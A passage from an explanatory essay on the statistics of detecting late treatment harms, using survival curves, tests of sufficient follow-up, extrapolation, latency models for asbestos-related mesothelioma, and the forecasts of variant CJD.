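Doubling Y doubles the information. Beyond T, Y is zero, and so is the information.

A treatment whose use is growing can therefore have an enormous record for the first year and a thin one for later years. Imagine that 1,000 people started a drug in January 2016, another 10,000 in January 2020 and another million in January 2025. By January 2026 nobody has dropped out or come to harm. The rule of three gives these limits:

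| Year after first dose | People observed throughout that year | 95% upper limit on the risk in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,011,000 | 3 in 1 million |
| Each of the 2nd to 6th | 11,000 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| Each of the 7th to 10th | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 11th onwards | 0 | No limit |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that over a million people had used the drug, some of them for ten years. But if another 100 million people had started in January 2025, only the first row would change.

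### What it is reasonable to believe about later years

A likelihood ratio of 1 has a simple consequence in Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. The rule for comparing two explanations is:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert thinks a drug is 90% likely to be harmless, 9% likely to cause harm within nine years and 1% likely to cause harm only after that. A billion people then take it for nine years without harm. This nearly rules out early harm, unless it is extraordinarily rare. The other two possibilities keep their ratio of 90 to 1, so the expert should now think the drug is about 98.9% likely to be harmless and 1.1% likely to cause late harm.

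The expert is right to be more confident in the drug, but all the extra confidence comes from ruling out early harm. A colleague who initially thought late harm was as likely as no harm would still think so after nine years and a billion patients.

A treatment introduced last year has no ten-year record whether it is safe or dangerous, so the missing data is not evidence of harm. A short record can reasonably justify confidence when other knowledge makes late harm unlikely. Regulators rely on such knowledge in the E1 guideline, which assumes that most side effects first appear within a few months. Someone might also worry less about a single dose that leaves the body in a day than about a substance like dioxin, which stays for years. In both cases the confidence about later years comes from experience with other treatments or from biology, and more patients with the same short follow-up would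 not add to it.

Statisticians who project survival accept this. Jackson (2023) describes *survextrap*, software that combines trial results with longer-term data and expert judgement, and calls the relative effect of a new treatment "generally unknowable beyond the horizon of its trial".

### Where a survival curve stops

Researchers often present follow-up as a survival curve, which shows the share of patients who have not yet had some event, such as death, a tumour or a failed implant. For many patients, observation stops before the event happens, because they move away or the study ends. Their records are *censored*, meaning researchers know the event had not happened by a certain date but not whether it happened later. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010), in *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, explain that this rules out the usual ways of calculating an average survival time. For example, averaging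 only the patients who had the event during observation would leave out anyone who had it afterwards.

The *Kaplan–Meier curve* avoids this problem by including each patient for as long as they are under observation. The curve starts at 100%, and whenever someone has the event, researchers multiply its current height by the fraction of people under observation at that time who did not have it.

Take ten patients. One has the event in year two, so the curve falls to 9/10, or 90%. Two move away in year three, which leaves the curve where it is but reduces the number under observation to seven. Another patient has the event in year four, and the curve falls to 90% × 6/7, or about 77%. The other six stay well until their follow-up ends, the last of them at nine years. The curve is flat from year four to year nine and then stops, because there is nobody left from whom to calculate a fraction.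 With a million patients the steps would be much smaller, but a curve with nine years of follow-up would still stop at nine years. (The method also assumes that people who leave have the same risk as people who stay.)

Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021), in *Splitting the Sample at the Largest Uncensored Observation*, describe how statisticians' views of the flat stretch at the end changed. Some early statisticians proposed removing it by treating the longest record as if it had ended in an event. Statisticians later realised that a flat stretch could be informative, since it might mean that some people would never have the event.

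### Tests of sufficient follow-up

Cancer researchers want to know when a flat stretch means that the remaining patients are cured. In the 1990s Maller and Zhou defined follow-up as *sufficient* if the longest possible follow-up reaches the latest time at which an uncured patient can have the event. The height of the flat stretch is then a good estimate of the share of patients cured. If follow-up is too short, the curve has not finished falling, and the estimate is too high. For a treatment harm, the "cured" would be the people the treatment will never harm.

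Nobody knows the latest possible time of an event in advance, so statisticians have devised tests of whether follow-up was long enough. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) analyses Maller and Zhou's test, which assumes at the outset that follow-up is too short. The test compares the flat stretch after the last event with an equally long period just before it. If many patients had the event in the earlier period and none did afterwards, the events have probably run out. This reasoning fails if events can stop before the study ends and resume afterwards.

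In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom start from the opposite assumption, that follow-up is long enough. They make two estimates of the share of patients who will eventually have the event, one from the height of the flat stretch and one by projecting the last part of the curve forwards. A large gap between the estimates suggests that follow-up was too short. The projection assumes that late events thin out in a regular way, as they do in most standard formulas for survival times.

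They tried this on American cancer-registry data with almost 19 years of follow-up. Among 2,624 patients with a type of leukaemia, the last death from the disease came at 12.5 years, and 210 patients were followed for longer. The flat stretch and the projection both put eventual deaths from leukaemia at about 72%, so the test gave no reason to think follow-up was too short. Among 8,618 women with breast cancer, deaths from the cancer continued until 18.25 years. The flat stretch implied that 34% would eventually die of it, but the projection gave 42%, and the test rejected the assumption that follow-up was long enough.

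In a small study, passing this test is weak evidence that follow-up was long enough. In one set of simulations where follow-up was too short, Xie and colleagues detected the problem less than 3% of the time with 400 patients and 78% of the time with 1,800. Having more patients helped, but the simulated event times also followed the kind of regular pattern the test assumes.

Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, argue that Maller and Zhou's definition is unrealistic because cancer can return after 20 years, though it rarely does. They call follow-up "practically" sufficient if only a small share, such as 1%, of the patients who will ever have the event will have it after the study ends. Their test assumes that late events become no more frequent over time, and the researcher must choose a time after which events are practically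 impossible.

Suppose a study ends at year 20, 40% of patients will eventually have the event, and events never become more frequent over time. The researcher assumes that no events will happen after year 30. If more than 1% of the events are still to come, more than 0.4% of the original patients must have them within ten years, which averages more than 0.04% per year. Because the rate never rises, it must be at least that high when the study ends. If it is clearly lower, the researcher can conclude that less than 1% of the events remain.

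Yuen and Musta applied the test to 1,233 breast cancer patients diagnosed in 1992, using American registry records that ran to 347 months, or about 29 years. They also cut the records off at earlier dates, as if the study had ended sooner. The table shows p-values for their preferred version of the test, set to allow up to 2.5% of the deaths to occur after follow-up ends, and for an older test by Maller and Zhou. A value below 0.05 counts as evidence that follow-up was long enough.

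| Records cut off at | New test, assuming almost no deaths after 30 years | New test, assuming almost no deaths after 40 years | Older test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 months | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| 240 months | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.368 |
| 300 months | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.368 |
| 320 months | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| 340 months | 0.305 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 347 months | 0.007 | 0.931 | 0.135 |

Neither 15 nor 25 years of follow-up was enough on any of these tests. The full 29 years was enough if deaths practically end at 30 years, but not if they can continue to 40. With the stricter 1% threshold, it was not enough under either assumption. The older test gave a favourable result at 320 months but an unfavourable one when more follow-up became available, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

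None of these tests can rule out a second wave of harm. Imagine a drug that causes an allergic reaction in 3% of patients in the first year, nothing in the next nine, and cancer in 5% of the remaining healthy patients each year after that. At year nine, the curve has been flat at 97% for eight years. On the older test, the p-value would be about 0.05 with 100 patients and less than one in a trillion with 1,000. Adding patients would make researchers more certain of a false conclusion, because the drug violates the test's assumption that events continue up to the end of the study. It also violates Yuen and Musta's assumption that events never become more frequent, and Xie and colleagues' assumption that events follow a regular pattern.

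A second wave of harm can appear after the first has begun to subside. Among the atomic-bomb survivors, excess leukaemia had peaked and was falling quickly when the excess of solid cancers began to show.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

Researchers routinely extend survival curves beyond the available follow-up, because health services have to decide whether a cancer drug is worth its price before anyone knows how long patients will live on it. Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data*, cite reviews of such decisions by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Every cancer appraisal from 2011 to 2017 involved extrapolation, which on average extended 2.9 years of evidence on effectiveness to 25.2 years.

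The usual way to estimate what happens after follow-up ends is to fit a formula for the hazard to the trial data and extend it. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, show that several formulas can fit the same trial well but diverge widely after the trial ends. When NICE assessed tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, the estimated share of patients cured differed by 35 percentage points depending on the model.

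The choice of formula matters even more when there are no cases to fit. Suppose a million patients take a drug for nine years and none is harmed. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the nine-year risk is 3 in a million. If the hazard is constant, the limit on the risk by year 30 is 10 in a million. If the accumulated hazard grows with the fifth power of time, the limit is about 1 in 800, and if it grows with the tenth power, about 40%. All three curves fit the nine-year record equally well. A billion patients would bring the 40% down to about 0.05%, so more patients do help once the formula is fixed, but a steeper formula could cancel that gain. The delayed drug, which has no hazard for ten years, follows none of these formulas.

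Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, tested survival projections on the records of 1,853 Dutch patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They hid the later years, fitted a range of curves to the earlier ones and compared the projections with the patients' actual survival. For one trial group with an average age of 74, projections from the first three years put average survival anywhere from 5 to 22.5 years. Errors were large when follow-up was under three years, "irrespective of the sample size", and low overall with eight years or more. Even then, projections could be some way off for patients who were still alive when the shortened records ended.

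That study had only 122 to 637 patients per group. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that Gray and colleagues, who used registry groups of at least 5,407 patients, predicted ten-year survival well with flexible curves, even from short follow-up. Larger numbers can evidently improve a projection when the later years follow a pattern already present in the early ones.

Other checks usually found smaller errors. Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, re-examined a trial of avelumab in 88 people with a rare skin cancer. Every curve they fitted to the earliest results underestimated average survival over the first three years, by 0.5 to 1.1 months. For the cancer drug larotrectinib, *What did time reveal* (2025) compares a projection from 2018 data with results from 2024. The projection was that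 48% of patients would be alive at eight years, and the observed figure was 53%. But it was also that only 15% would be alive without their cancer progressing at six years, and the observed figure was 30%.

Extrapolation is easier in these cases because patients were already dying or getting worse during the trials, so researchers had a rate to extend. Before a late harm begins, they have no such rate. More flexible curves do not solve this. Latimer and Adler point out that the usual flexible models produce no new turning points after the data end unless researchers add outside information, which they rarely do. Without it, a curve fitted to nine years of data showing no harm will not start to fall in year ten.

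Jackson shows how much outside information can help, using a five-year trial that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus the drug cetuximab for head and neck cancer. Based only on the trial data, patients given radiotherapy alone would live an average of 5.0 of the next 20 years, with an uncertainty range from 3.8 to 7.1. Jackson then added registry records of similar patients from 5 to 25 years after diagnosis, assuming that they had the same survival as the trial's radiotherapy-only group. The range narrowed to between 5.1 and 6.6 years because the registry patients had been observed at those later times.

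Adding the registry records did not narrow the estimate of cetuximab's benefit. Using the trial alone, the drug was estimated to add 1.1 years of life over 20 years, with a range from a loss of 0.2 years to a gain of 2.6. With the registry records, the estimate was 1.2 years and the range was slightly wider. The range narrowed clearly only when Jackson assumed, based on an earlier judgement about how the drug works, that its effect would disappear by the sixth year.

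## How much sooner the first late cases appear in a larger population

Latency varies from person to person, so a billion patients should include a few whom a treatment harms unusually early. The delayed drug in the two-drug example had no such patients only because its hazard was exactly zero for ten years. Few real harms are likely to start that abruptly. If the early hazard is very low but not zero, a large enough population will include some early cases, and researchers will learn of the harm sooner. How much sooner depends on how steeply the risk rises.

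### A risk that grows as a power of time

Suppose that by t years after exposure a treatment has harmed a fraction c × t^k of patients, where c and k are constants and the fraction is still small. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is larger, the hazard starts near zero and rises. When N patients start together, the expected number of cases by time t is N × c × t^k. Setting this equal to m and solving for t gives the time T by which researchers can expect m cases:

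T = (m / (N × c))^(1/k)

With a thousand times as many patients, T is therefore shorter by a factor of 1,000^(1/k). This factor is 1,000 if k is 1, but only 10 if k is 3 and about 4 if k is 5.

The table applies the formula to four invented treatments. By year 30, each has given 1% of patients an illness that nobody else gets. The table lists the time at which three cases are expected, which gives a 95% chance of at least one.

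| k | 1,000 patients | 1 million patients | 1 billion patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 24 years | 5.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 7 | 25 years | 9.4 years | 3.5 years |

So the objection is partly right. Even when k is 5, treating a million people instead of a thousand would bring the first warning forward by about 18 years. But the times in the last column are correct only if the formula holds very soon after exposure, which is doubtful for most cancers.

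### Where steep powers come from

The best-known explanation for steeply rising risks comes from cancer research. In *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) compared death rates at different ages in England and Wales. For cancers of the stomach, bowel and pancreas, the rate rose roughly as the sixth power of age between 25 and 74, so it would be 64 times as high at 60 as at 30. The best-fitting powers for individual cancers ranged from about 5 to 6.5.

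They developed an idea of Nordling's and showed that this pattern would arise if a cell had to go through seven changes in a fixed order to become a cancer. Suppose each change has a small, constant chance of happening per year. The chance that the first has happened by age t is then roughly proportional to t, and the chance that the first six have all happened is roughly proportional to t^6. The seventh change happens at a constant rate after that, so the hazard also grows as t^6, and the hazard added up over time grows as t^7. In this model, k is the number of changes.

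Armitage and Doll did not think they had proved that cancer has seven stages. Fewer stages would be enough if one of the changes became more likely with age. They also pointed out that deaths from coronary thrombosis and brain haemorrhage rise with age in a similar way, and doubted that all these diseases share one mechanism.

For a treatment, a great deal depends on which change it speeds up. According to their formula, a brief exposure at age t₀ that affects change number s (from 1 to 6) adds to the hazard at age t in proportion to:

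t₀^(s−1) × (t − t₀)^(6−s)

If the treatment affects the first change, the altered cells still need six more, so the excess hazard grows as the fifth power of time since exposure and k is 6. If it affects the sixth change, the excess hazard appears at once and stays constant, so k is 1 and the first cases appear much sooner in a larger population. (This ignores the time a tumour needs to grow before doctors can detect it.) In this second case, the excess would be 32 times as large in patients treated at 60 as in patients treated at 30, because older people have many more cells that have already been through five changes.

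A treatment that makes existing tumours grow faster could also cause an early excess, though perhaps a small one. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, calculate the effect of an exposure that only brings diagnosis forward. The incidence of brain tumours in adults rises by at most about 5% with each year of age, so diagnosing every tumour a year earlier would raise the rate by about 5%. To double the rate, diagnosis would have to come about 14 years earlier.

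### Measured values of k

Asbestos provides some of the best measurements, because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is very rare in people who have not been exposed to it. In *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (1982), Peto, Seidman and Selikoff analysed 236 cases among 17,800 North American insulation workers. Among men first employed between 1922 and 1946, the death rate was proportional to the 3.2 power of time since first exposure. The same power fitted four other groups of workers reasonably well from 15 years after exposure. Peto and colleagues preferred to describe the power as "between 3 and 4", which puts k between 4 and 5. Age at first exposure made little difference, as the multi-stage model predicts for an agent that affects an early change.

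Smoking gives a similar figure for k. According to Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, the excess rate of lung cancer grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of years someone has smoked, so k is about 5. The excess rate is also roughly proportional to the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Someone who smokes half a pack a day for 40 years smokes as many cigarettes as someone who smokes two packs a day for ten years, but by this formula has 64 times the excess rate. In mice whose skin researchers painted with benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, the tumour rate grew as the third power of the duration of exposure, so k was 4.

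These are all cancers, and in the last two examples exposure continued throughout. Other late harms could have quite different values of k.

### Adding a background rate

The calculations so far assume that nobody gets the illness without the treatment. Suppose instead that untreated people get it at a constant rate b per year. By time T, about N × b × T of the treated patients would have it anyway. As in a trial, the excess has to stand out from the chance variation in that number, which is typically about its square root. If it has to be z times as large, detection becomes possible when:

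N × c × T^k = z × √(N × b × T)

Dividing both sides by N × c × √T leaves T only on the left:

T^(k − 1/2) = z × √b / (c × √N)

Squaring both sides and taking the root gives:

T = (z² × b / (c² × N))^(1/(2k − 1))

The exponent of N is now 1/(2k − 1) instead of 1/k. The next table shows how many times sooner researchers could detect a harm with a thousand times as many patients.

| k | No background cases | Constant background rate |
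|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose the invented treatment with a k of 5 causes an illness that 1 in 1,000 untreated people also get each year. If the excess has to be three times the chance variation, it would be detectable in a million patients after about 15.5 years, compared with 5.9 years if untreated people never got the illness. In a billion patients, it would be detectable after about 7.2 years. Giving more weight to recent years, when a late harm stands out more, would shorten these waits by about a tenth, but they would still depend on the same power of N.

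Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that researchers know the background rate exactly. After 7.2 years, the billion patients would have had about 7.2 million background cases and only 8,000 excess ones, an increase of about 0.1%, and the bias in health records could easily be larger than that. Suppose researchers would accept an excess as real only if it were at least 10% of the background cases. The condition is then c × T^k = 0.1 × b × T, which does not depend on N, so they would have to wait about 22 years however many people took the treatment.

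### A bell-shaped latency

A power of time can't describe the whole course of a harm that peaks and then declines. In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a log-normal curve, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the late side, to the latency of variant CJD, the fatal brain disease that people caught from BSE-contaminated cattle products. Based on about 174 British patients with the most susceptible genetic type, the mean latency was 12.06 years and the standard deviation was 3.41 years.

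To find the share of eventual cases that would appear by a given year, the first step is to convert these figures to a logarithmic scale. The mean of the logarithm is then about 2.451 and its standard deviation about 0.277. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386, which is 3.84 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal curve has about 1 part in 16,000 below that point. The same calculation for other years gives:

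| Years since exposure | Share of eventual cases that have appeared |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 830 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9 billion |

Around year four, this curve rises about as steeply as the fifteenth power of time, so a larger population brings the first case forward even less than in the earlier examples. If 174 people will eventually fall ill, the first case is expected after about 5.8 years. With 174,000 eventual cases, it is expected after 3.4 years. With 174 million, a million times as many as in the first example, it is expected after 2.4 years, which is less than three and a half years sooner.

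These figures depend on the assumption that the log-normal curve is accurate far out in its early tail, which 174 patients can't establish. Even if none of them had fallen ill within four years of infection, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 1 in 58 cases appear that early, so the curve's figure of 1 in 16,000 comes from its assumed shape.

Roberts and colleagues also tried a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails, to see how it affected their forecast of future cases. They give its two parameters as 11.37 and 2.44 years. If these are its centre and scale, and the curve is cut off at zero, about 1 in 68 cases would appear by year two and 1 in 27 by year four. The year-two figure is more than 100 million times the log-normal one. The Cauchy curve probably exaggerates the number of early cases, but the comparison shows that a fitted curve is weak evidence about events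 rarer than those used to fit it.

### The limit set by a minimum latency

If a harm has a minimum latency, no population is large enough to reveal it any sooner. Suppose the minimum is L years and the risk then grows as a power of the time after L. The formula becomes:

T = L + (m / (N × c))^(1/k)

More patients shorten only the second part. The asbestos workers show how much this can matter. Peto and colleagues found that a second formula also fitted the death rates, with no risk for ten years and then a rate that grew as the square of the remaining time. Beyond 15 years it fitted as well as the original formula, and before that it fitted better. If both are set to the insulation workers' rate at 30 years, which was 2.3 deaths per 1,000 per year, they give these times for the first three expected deaths:

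| Number of workers | Risk rises from the first day | No risk for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 years | 21.6 years |
| 1 million | 3.9 years | 11.2 years |
| 1 billion | 9 months | 10.1 years |

For a thousand workers the two formulas give nearly the same result, but for a million their results differ by more than seven years. The recorded cases fit the second formula better. In a review of 21 studies covering 1,105 cases of mesothelioma, the shortest latency was 11 years and the median was 32.

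The US World Trade Center Health Program used that review to set one of its minimum latencies. The program covers people exposed to dust and fumes from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it needs a rule for deciding which cancers appeared too soon for the exposure to have caused them. Howard (2012), in *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer*, gives the following values in the revision of January 2015:

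| Cancer | Minimum latency | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 11 years | Observed cases after asbestos exposure |
| Most other solid cancers | 4 years | Low estimates in models of radiation risk |
| Thyroid cancer | 2.5 years | Low estimates in models of radiation risk |
| Most childhood cancers | 1 year | A National Academy of Sciences report |
| Leukaemia, lymphoma and related cancers | 146 days | Low estimates in models of radiation risk |

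Most of these figures do not measure the earliest possible case. When the evidence came from statistical models, the program chose the shortest available estimate so that doubtful cases would count in the patient's favour. Observed minimums for particular causes are often longer. Howard cites 12 years for liver cancer after exposure to vinyl chloride, and for lung cancer, 5 years after exposure to chromium, 9 after soot and 19 after asbestos. EHN's *Families push for cancer benefits decades after 9/11 exposure* reports that some relatives of people whose cancers appeared within four years still consider the program's rule too strict and are trying to get it changed.

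An observed minimum latency is the shortest among the cases researchers studied, and a larger group could include a shorter one. This makes it hard to tell whether the hazard before that minimum is zero or only very low.

Howard found that heavier exposure causes more cancers, but that studies of people do not support the idea that it makes them appear sooner. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* (Berry, Reid and colleagues, 2012) reports results that fit this, from an asbestos mine in Western Australia. The rate of mesothelioma in the lining of the lungs reached 200 per 100,000 person-years after about 21 years in the most heavily exposed workers, but only after 32 to 42 years in the least exposed. But the share of these cancers that appeared within 25 years was similar, at 18% and 11%, a difference that chance could explain. Heavier exposure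 seems to have acted much like a larger population. It produced more cases at every stage, so the total reached any given number sooner, without clearly changing how long each cancer took to appear.

### Why early cases do not reveal the size of the harm

A few early cases may be enough to show that a harm exists, as with DES, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people it will eventually affect. Suppose a million people take a treatment and three of them have a very unusual cancer by year five. The number of cases by year 30 will be about 3 × 6³, or 650, if k is 3, and about 3 × 6⁵, or 23,000, if k is 5. Chance adds further uncertainty, because three cases could easily occur when the expected number was one or eight.

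At Wittenoom, most of the harm came long after the first warning. The company that ran the blue asbestos mine there from 1943 to 1966 employed 6,489 men and 419 women. In 1960, a report from South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people exposed to the same type of asbestos. Doctors reported the first case in a Wittenoom worker that November and the second in 1969. By the end of 2008, there had been 329. Only 15 appeared within 20 years of the worker's first exposure, and the shortest delay was 12 years and 9 months.

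Even dozens of deaths left the eventual total very uncertain. By 1986, researchers knew of 84 deaths from mesothelioma among the men, and their forecasts of the total by 2020 ranged from 339 to 738, depending on the formula. Berry and colleagues later compared three of the formulas with the deaths recorded by the end of 2008. A formula using a simple power of time predicted 509 deaths, while one that allowed for asbestos gradually leaving the lungs predicted 297. The second was much closer to the actual number, 302, but it had begun to predict too few deaths, with 63 predicted in the last eight years and 74 observed.

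Early cases also make the latency look too short, because slower cases have not had time to appear. Brims (2021) reports in *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* that the latency in Western Australia's mesothelioma registry was 26 years for people diagnosed between 1960 and 1979 but 52 years for those diagnosed between 2010 and 2019. Most of the exposure had happened decades earlier, so the people still being diagnosed were necessarily those with long latencies, even though the disease had not become slower.

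A larger population does help in estimating the size of the harm, because the timing of the early cases contains information about k. If the risk follows a power of time and there are no background cases, an estimate of k is typically off by about k divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 100 cases by year five and a true k of 5, the typical error is 0.5, which would make a forecast for year 30 too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. With 10,000 cases, the forecast would typically be within about 10% of the true value.

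That accuracy depends on the same power holding for another 25 years. But at Wittenoom, the mesothelioma rate appeared to stop rising 40 to 50 years after first exposure.

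## The British exposure to BSE and the forecasts of variant CJD

In the 1990s, British epidemiologists had to forecast the course of *variant CJD* (variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease), a new fatal brain disease, from a handful of early cases, much as others had done with mesothelioma at Wittenoom. Tens of millions of people had eaten beef during an epidemic of *BSE* (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease"), and a few had caught variant CJD, its human form. Several groups published forecasts both before and after the average latency of about twelve years had passed, so readers can compare what the groups could work out at each stage.

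### From cattle feed to people

BSE and variant CJD both come from prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Cattle caught BSE from feed containing the processed remains of other cattle. Vets identified the first case in November 1986, and the government banned such feed in July 1988, but the epidemic in cattle did not peak until four or five years later. Smith explains in *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* that calves were probably infected in their first year and fell ill an average of four or five years later.

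Most infected cattle never fell ill, because farmers usually sent them to slaughter at 24 to 30 months old. *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002) estimated that about 750,000 infected animals entered the British food supply.

Most of the UK's nearly 60 million people ate beef products, but nobody knows how many of them swallowed infectious material. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* (Chen and Wang, 2014) counted only meat from cattle within about a year of developing symptoms, when the animals are most infectious. It estimated that about 5.1 million people who had eaten such meat were still alive at the end of 2013, or about twice as many if infected carcasses had contaminated other meat during processing. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the number of people in an ordinary drug trial.

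In early 1989 an official working party concluded that the risk to people "appears remote" (Hansard, 1989). Prion diseases seldom pass from one species to another, and people had eaten sheep with a related disease, scrapie, for centuries without apparent harm. The government still banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food that November, and in 1990 it set up a unit to watch for unusual cases of CJD.

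Human exposure to BSE peaked in 1989, and the first known deaths from variant CJD came in 1995. For five years after the peak, there were no known deaths, even though millions of people had been exposed. By March 1996 the unit had found ten cases, and government advisers concluded that exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban was the most likely explanation, according to POST, Parliament's science office.

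In some ways this harm was harder to study than a harm from a treatment. Doctors know who took a drug and when, but nobody knew who had eaten infectious beef, in which year, or how many people had been infected as a result. There was also no unexposed comparison group, and relatives' accounts of patients' diets differed little from accounts given for people without the disease. The harm was easier to study in another way, because the background rate was close to zero. CJD had rarely occurred in young people before, and the damage to patients' brains looked distinctive.

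### Back-calculation

To forecast the human epidemic, researchers used *back-calculation*, a method that statisticians had developed for AIDS. It connects the number of cases each year with the number of earlier infections and the latency:

cases in year u = the sum, over all earlier years t, of (infections in year t) × (share of infected people who fall ill u − t years later)

Anyone who knows two of three quantities, the number of infections, the latency and the number of cases, can work out the third. For cattle, Ghani and colleagues knew the number of cases and had a reasonable idea of the latency from an experiment in which researchers fed infected brain to healthy cattle. Half the animals fell ill within about 40 to 50 months. Ghani and colleagues used this to estimate past infections, and then used that estimate to predict new cases. Their 1996 forecast, based on cases up to the end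 of 1995, matched the following years well, although extra culling complicates the comparison.

Forecasters knew only the number of human cases. Suppose everyone caught the infection on the same day, and 20 people have fallen ill eight years later. That count fits equally well with an eventual total of 200 cases if 10% of them appear within eight years, 2,000 if 1% do, and 200,000 if 0.01% do.

The trend in cases provides some evidence about the size of the epidemic. If the first 20 cases are only the start of an enormous epidemic, the yearly number should keep rising steeply, so each year without a steep rise makes such an epidemic less likely. But researchers have to wait to see the trend. Roy Anderson, who led one of the forecasting groups, later told Prospect magazine that they had not known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear, and said, "I think in a normal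 world we wouldn't have published."

### How the forecasts narrowed

The first forecast, in January 1997, was based on 14 cases. Simon Cousens, a statistician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, told reporters that anything from hundreds to thousands of further cases would fit the data. Leff reported in BioWorld Today that Cousens thought the small number of cases so far had helped to rule out the most catastrophic possibilities, but that a large epidemic was still possible.

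Anderson's group, which included Ghani, then published a series of forecasts from similar models. In 1998 they warned that the uncertainty would remain very high for another three to five years. The table shows how their upper limit changed as they added data. The death figures come from later counts, and the percentages show them as a share of the 178 cases Britain has recorded to date.

| Data up to the end of | Years since peak exposure | Deaths so far | Share of the 178 | Upper limit of the forecast |
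|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 8 | 23 | 13% | Over a million |
| 1999 | 10 | 56 | 31% | 136,000 |
| 2000 | 11 | 84 | 47% | About 50,000 |
| 2001 | 12 | 104 | 58% | About 7,000 |
| 2002 | 13 | 121 | 68% | 540 |

The first two limits are the largest total epidemics among the scenarios that fitted the data. The last three are the upper ends of 95% prediction intervals for further deaths, so they are not strictly comparable with the first two. Among those three, the limit fell more than ninetyfold in two years. Hardly anyone new was exposed in that time, and only 37 more deaths were added to the data. The forecast changed because deaths fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 and then 17, whereas a very large epidemic would have required them to keep rising.

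The famous figure of 136,000 deaths was the upper end of a set of scenarios published in August 2000, not a best guess. The lower end was 63. Connor (2000), in *Scientists scale back predictions of CJD epidemic*, reported that the total would probably stay below 6,000 if the average latency was no longer than 60 years, and could reach 136,000 only if it was longer. The researchers also said that the upper limit would fall to about 20,000 if fewer than 15 people a year got the disease over the next three years. Deaths averaged about 22 a year from 2000 to 2002, but because they were declining, the upper limit fell far below 20,000.

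The forecasts narrowed only partly because time had passed. Ghani and colleagues attribute much of the drop from over a million to 136,000 to the patients' ages, since most were young. If young people simply had a shorter latency, the average age of new patients should have risen over the years, and it had not. This suggested that young people were more susceptible or had eaten more infectious meat, which meant that fewer people were at high risk.

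The forecasts also depended on the choice of model. d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, found that the cases so far were compatible with anywhere from a few hundred to several million infections. But if millions of people were infected, the small number of cases by then would mean that the average latency was well beyond a human lifespan. Nearly all of those infected would die of something else first, so there would be at most several thousand cases. That limit was far below the 50,000 that Anderson's group obtained from cases up to the same date. Huillard d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2003) added in a longer account of the work, *The predictability of the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, that without a reliable test for infection, the number infected would stay uncertain for at least several years,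 even if few people fell ill.

Some forecasters had predicted a small epidemic from the start. In December 1998 two scientists at City University in London put the most likely total at 87 deaths, according to Farmers Weekly's *Fewer than 100 to die from CJD* (1998). Britain passed that number in early 2001. Later that year another team predicted no more than about 400 cases, and their certainty surprised Cousens, according to Innovations Report's *BSE’s epidemic proportions*. Both forecasts were much closer to the outcome than the upper limits in the table. But they depended on assumptions that the data could not yet confirm, so nobody could have known at the time to trust them over the others.

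By early 2003, Anderson's group could give a useful best estimate as well as a limit. They expected 40 more deaths, with a 95% range from 9 to 540, among people with the same genetic type as every patient tested by then. Britain has since recorded about 57 more deaths, including a few people who caught the disease from blood transfusions or had another genetic type.

The forecasts became informative before the full latency had passed because some people fell ill early. Researchers could rule out an epidemic of millions when fewer than a third of the eventual deaths had occurred. If ten times as many people had been infected, about ten times as many would have fallen ill early, and the trend would have been clearer. But in 1997 researchers would still have had to assume how the latency curve continued after the eighth year, and that assumption accounted for much of the difference between hundreds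 of deaths and hundreds of thousands.

### Testing stored tissue for infection

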